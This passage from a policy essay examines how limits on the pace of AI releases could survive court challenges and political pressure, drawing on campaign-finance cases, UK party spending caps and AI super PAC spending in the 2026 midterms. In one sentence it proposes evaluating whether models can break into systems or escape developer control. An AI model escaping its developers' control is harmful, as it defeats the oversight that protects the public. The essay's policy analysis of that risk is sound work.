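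A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23. Anthropic has since restored access, which may leave the court with little to decide. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it acted unreasonably.

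Adam Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) asked in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who may see it. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had limited at the government's request. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain it.

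Conner works for a think tank critical of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the same events as an involuntary preapproval regime. Conner concedes that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was. Officials could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other.

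A compulsory limit would need a statute, whether existing or new, as an essay on Just Security argued in June, and Mark and Scher agree. A voluntary limit is harder to challenge because there is no order for a judge to review. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court treated the notices as censorship even though compliance was nominally voluntary. An AI company could make the same argument if its model's outputs are speech, though it would have to sue the officials who decide when its next model may launch.

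The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends a public process that also binds the next administration. People who want to limit the pace of AI development have a practical reason to agree, because a court could strike down a limit based on a stretched reading of export law in the first serious lawsuit.

### Drafting the purpose

A court might treat a limit on AI as a restriction on speech, so the legislature should state a purpose that would survive that treatment. A finding that developers spend too much on training, or that smaller companies deserve a fair chance, would repeat the mistake Congress made when it limited campaign spending in 1974. A better finding would be that evaluators need 60 days to learn whether a new model can break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. This finding concerns physical and technical danger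 rather than what a model tells people, and it explains why the wait is 60 days. Citing the risk that models will persuade people of false things would make the law about speech again.

A law has to state its purpose from the start. Kavanaugh quoted an earlier warning against justifications "invented *post hoc* in response to litigation", and Arizona's experience suggests that officials should not describe a law one way in court and another on a website. Courts are more forgiving about politicians' speeches. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court refused to strike down a law merely because of what a few members of Congress had said about it. Lawmakers can therefore talk about ending a race, as long as the text gives a separate reason that is enough to justify the law.

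A limit's exemptions must also fit its purpose. The Supreme Court noted in its 2026 ruling that Congress had let parties spend freely on candidates' legal costs, which made little sense if the aim was to prevent corruption. An AI law that was justified by catastrophic risk but exempted military projects would invite the same objection.

Evidence is the hardest part of defending a limit on AI, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe. Judges who reject conjecture might argue, as Kavanaugh did about the states, that the feared harm has not appeared where there is no limit. But the Court does not always demand proof. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok because China might use the app to collect Americans' data, and it accepted Congress's forecast without evidence that China had already done so. The justices applied a less strict test because collecting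 data had nothing to do with what people said on the app. Congress had also worried about Chinese control over what users saw, but the Court concluded that it would have passed the law because of the data concern alone. An AI law meant both to improve safety and to restrain competition might survive in the same way if the safety purpose were enough to justify it.

The challenge to the party limits took from November 2022 to June 2026, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), but a judge can suspend a law within days. If a judge suspended a model's 60-day wait for two months, the wait would be over. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges can generally protect only those who sue, so one developer might escape the wait while its rivals still had to obey it, which would give every developer a reason to sue. Congress could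 reduce this risk by sending all challenges to one court with a short deadline, as it did with the TikTok law.

Lawmakers should also decide what happens if a court strikes down only part of the law. In 1976 the Supreme Court removed the spending caps and kept the contribution limits, so candidates could spend without limit but had to raise the money in small contributions, a system Congress had never voted for. An AI law might combine a limit on releases with a waiting period for internal use. If a court struck down only the waiting period, the remaining limit on releases could widen the leader's advantage. A clause voiding both parts if either is struck down would prevent that, but it would also let a company overturn the whole law by defeating one part.

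## Keeping a limit in force when competitors spend against it

Even if a limit survives in court, politicians still have to be willing to keep it. In campaign finance, the limit applies to those same politicians. AI companies have no seats in legislatures, but their executives and investors now spend heavily to influence who gets elected.

### Britain raises its party limit

Parliament first capped national party spending in 2000, at £30,000 for each constituency a party contested. The cap covers the 365 days before a general election. Ministers did not adjust it for inflation, and by 2023 it had lost about 45 percent of its real value, according to *Party finance* (Fisher, 2025). In November 2023 the Conservative government raised it to £54,010 per constituency, which increased the cap for a party contesting 631 seats from £18.9 million to £34.1 million.

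The minister could raise the limit without a new act or anyone's advice, because the law lets the government increase it in line with inflation. The Electoral Commission, which regulates party money, said it had not seen evidence to support the change. The limit applied to spending from 6 July, according to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*, so the increase came four months into the period it covered.

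Fisher considers the increase sensible and overdue, since printing and postage had become more expensive. Critics saw a partisan motive. Byline Times (2023) pointed out that in the previous four elections the Conservatives had spent 80 to 97 percent of the maximum and Labour 42 to 69 percent, so only the Conservatives seemed likely to use the increase.

The Conservatives' donations then fell sharply. During the 2024 campaign they raised £1.9 million in declared donations, while Labour raised £9.5 million. Between the 2019 and 2024 elections, Labour's campaign spending rose from £12 million to £30 million and the Conservatives' from £16 million to £24 million, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* (2026). All parties together spent a record £94 million in 2024.

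Fisher concludes that only Labour benefited from the higher limit and that, if the motive for raising it was partisan, "it backfired". This is slightly overstated, because the Conservatives also spent more than the old limit allowed. But the old limit would have held both parties to about £18.9 million, and the new one let Labour outspend the Conservatives by £6 million. The money probably didn't decide the election, since Labour was far ahead in the polls long before the campaign.

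Labour, the party that gained most from the higher limit, now wants to lower it. In August 2026 two Labour ministers wrote that the limits were too high and asked for recommendations by July 2027 (Rayner and Haigh, 2026, *Letter to the Electoral Commission*). Two weeks later two cryptocurrency billionaires gave £36 million each to Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party (Mortimer, 2026, *Why Reform UK Could Be Forced to Hand Back Their £72m Donations*). The letter came first, so those gifts can't explain it, although the ministers were already worried about large donors. The sequence fits the contest model, in which the side that expects to be outspent favours a ceiling.

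### A limit its own government would not defend

The US government stopped defending the limits on what parties could spend in coordination with their candidates a year before the Supreme Court struck them down. A federal appeals court had upheld the limits in September 2024. The challengers, who were the Republican Party's Senate and House campaign committees and JD Vance, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Vance had become vice president by the time the government had to reply.

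On May 19, 2025, the Justice Department sided with the challengers, Holtzman Vogel's *In-Compliance* (2025) reported. Two weeks later the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) notified the Speaker of the House that it would not defend the law. Such notices give Congress a chance to defend the law itself, but Republicans controlled both chambers, and their own campaign committees had brought the case. In August the FEC, which had lost its quorum, also urged the Court to abolish the limits, according to Muyskens's *High Court Told To Lift 'Coordinated' Party Spending Caps* (2025).

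Three Democratic Party committees asked to defend the limits instead, and the Court agreed. It also appointed an outside lawyer to argue for the limits. They therefore had a serious defence, and the government's refusal to defend them probably did not change the votes of six justices who objected to the law's purpose.

The limit's defence depended on a competitor, the Democratic committees, which stood to lose from the ruling because they had about half as much money as the Republican ones. A safety charity might not be allowed to defend an AI limit in the same way, because American courts normally want a party to have a direct stake in the outcome. A rival developer that benefited from the limit could more easily show one.

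### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The AI race and the campaign spending race overlap in the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the vote, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the election spending came from two networks of super PACs, each with one arm supporting Republicans and one supporting Democrats.

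The Leading the Future network started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, each gave $25 million, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife together gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that it also wants to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules.

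Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition may achieve little if the gift frees other money for campaigning.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher count, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

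The networks then largely avoided close races. By late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. Its groups spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, the most they spent on any competitive race. Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

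Two days after the vote, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White put the AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, though late filings may raise that total. The $79 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised by selling shares the same month, so the industry could spend far more next time.

### What the money bought

The evidence that AI money decided who won is weak. Bores lost even though nearly twice as much AI money was spent for him as against him. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote an AI law, out of Congress, but it did not gain an obvious ally because Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, but this is poor evidence that the money had little effect, because Republicans lost many close races in November for reasons unrelated to AI.

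The cryptocurrency industry has used the same tactics for longer. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that candidates backed by Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which they were already the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

Spending on safe seats doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it may buy goodwill from people who will vote on the industry's laws. White thinks the networks have much of their leverage because lawmakers fear them. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for it, though some may have favoured the bill anyway. In 2026 the industry spent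 $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won, which should make lawmakers less afraid of the networks.

Lawmakers retreated more clearly in New York. In 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. After industry lobbying, the governor signed a version that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. She signed it six months before the primary in which Bores lost, so lobbying explains the change better than the millions spent on his race.

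Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to President Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in policy influence. But the administration already favoured light regulation, and in 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

The evidence of a backlash is stronger. On election day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores told The Intercept the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

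Much of this anger concerns data centres and jobs. A politician could conclude from it that opposing a data centre wins votes and still not know whether supporting a limit on the pace of AI research would. The money's effect on lawmakers will be easier to judge once Congress votes on a limit that the companies dislike.

### Does opposing money help?

Public First was created in response to Leading the Future, so the two networks are in a spending race with each other. Suppose a seat is worth $40 million to each of two networks that want opposite AI laws. Tullock's model suggests that a network without an opponent would get its way by spending almost nothing, but that once the other joined, each would spend $10 million and have an even chance. Opposition would therefore raise total spending to $20 million and halve the first network's chance of success.

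Money spent against the industry adds to the spending race but limits what the industry's money can buy. It may also reassure lawmakers that someone will help them if the industry attacks them for supporting a limit. But it makes them dependent on another set of AI donors. If Anthropic's money protects them, they may be slow to support a limit that Anthropic opposes.

The networks could instead agree to stay out of elections. Such a truce would be easier to check than a pacing agreement, because super PACs have to report their advertising within days. It also would not delay anyone's research. Antitrust law probably would not prevent it, just as it did not prevent the People's Pledge. The main difficulty is that individual donors and nonprofits with undisclosed funders would also have to comply. This idea is inferred from the campaign pledges, and no AI donors have tried it.

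### Designing a limit that lasts

If the British limits had risen automatically with inflation, the government would have lost its best argument for a sudden increase. The 80 percent rise comes to about 2.6 percent a year over 23 years, which few people would have noticed or fought over. The American limits on individual contributions to candidates already rise with inflation every two years.

However, Spotlight on Corruption argues that inflation is the wrong index for the limit because digital campaigning is getting cheaper. Average household disposable income also rose by only 28 percent while the limit rose by 80 percent, so parties had to rely more on large donors. It wants ministers to change the limit only on the Electoral Commission's recommendation, and the Commission to review it every five years.

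An AI limit based on computing power would need an index that tightens it as training methods improve. Companies would dispute estimates of the improvement, so an independent body should make them and publish its reasoning, and the new ceiling should take effect without a vote.

A deadline for renewal can help either side, depending on whether the limit continues if the vote fails. In the United States a bill normally needs a majority of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. If a limit expires after five years, its opponents need to block the renewal at only one of these points, whereas they have to win at all three to repeal a limit with no end date. But a badly designed limit is equally hard to repeal, and an AI rule may become outdated within a year or two. A law could require a review and a vote every two years, with the existing limit continuing if the vote fails.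 The regulator's emergency extensions to new methods, suggested earlier, should still expire, because no legislature has voted for them.

The FEC lost its quorum even though its commissioners may stay past their terms until replaced, so an AI regulator must be able to act when seats are empty. An AI law could let senior career officials enforce existing rules during a vacancy, though American courts might object to officials exercising that much power without Senate confirmation. Fees from developers could fund the agency, so that a hostile legislature could not quietly cut its budget.

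Ministers can also steer a regulator with no vacancies. Britain's Elections Act 2022 let the government write a statement of priorities for the Electoral Commission. A parliamentary committee found no independent evidence to support the first draft, and ministers withdrew it but published a revised version five months before the 2024 election. An AI regulator would need protection from government instructions as well as from vacancies.

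How quickly a limit takes effect matters because AI companies are getting richer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027. If the industry's resources double each year, a rule that takes 18 months to come into force will face opponents with nearly three times as much money as they had when it passed.

Britain is trying to solve this problem with a backdated rule. A bill now in the House of Lords would retrospectively cap donations from people living overseas at £100,000 a year. Mortimer reports that both of Reform UK's record donors lived abroad until very recently, so the party may have to return the money. But Picton and Hawley (2026) report in *Loose ends* that the government has tabled almost 300 amendments to the bill, and that the Electoral Commission's head worries about the "tight" time left to train parties and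 volunteers.

An AI law could similarly cover any model whose training began after the government announced its plans. That would remove the reason to rush, if the bill passed and courts accepted the backdating. The law could also start with a mild limit and tighten it on set dates, for instance with a waiting period of 14 days at first, 30 days after a year and 60 days after two. Companies that disliked the later steps would then have to win a vote to repeal them instead of blocking a new law.
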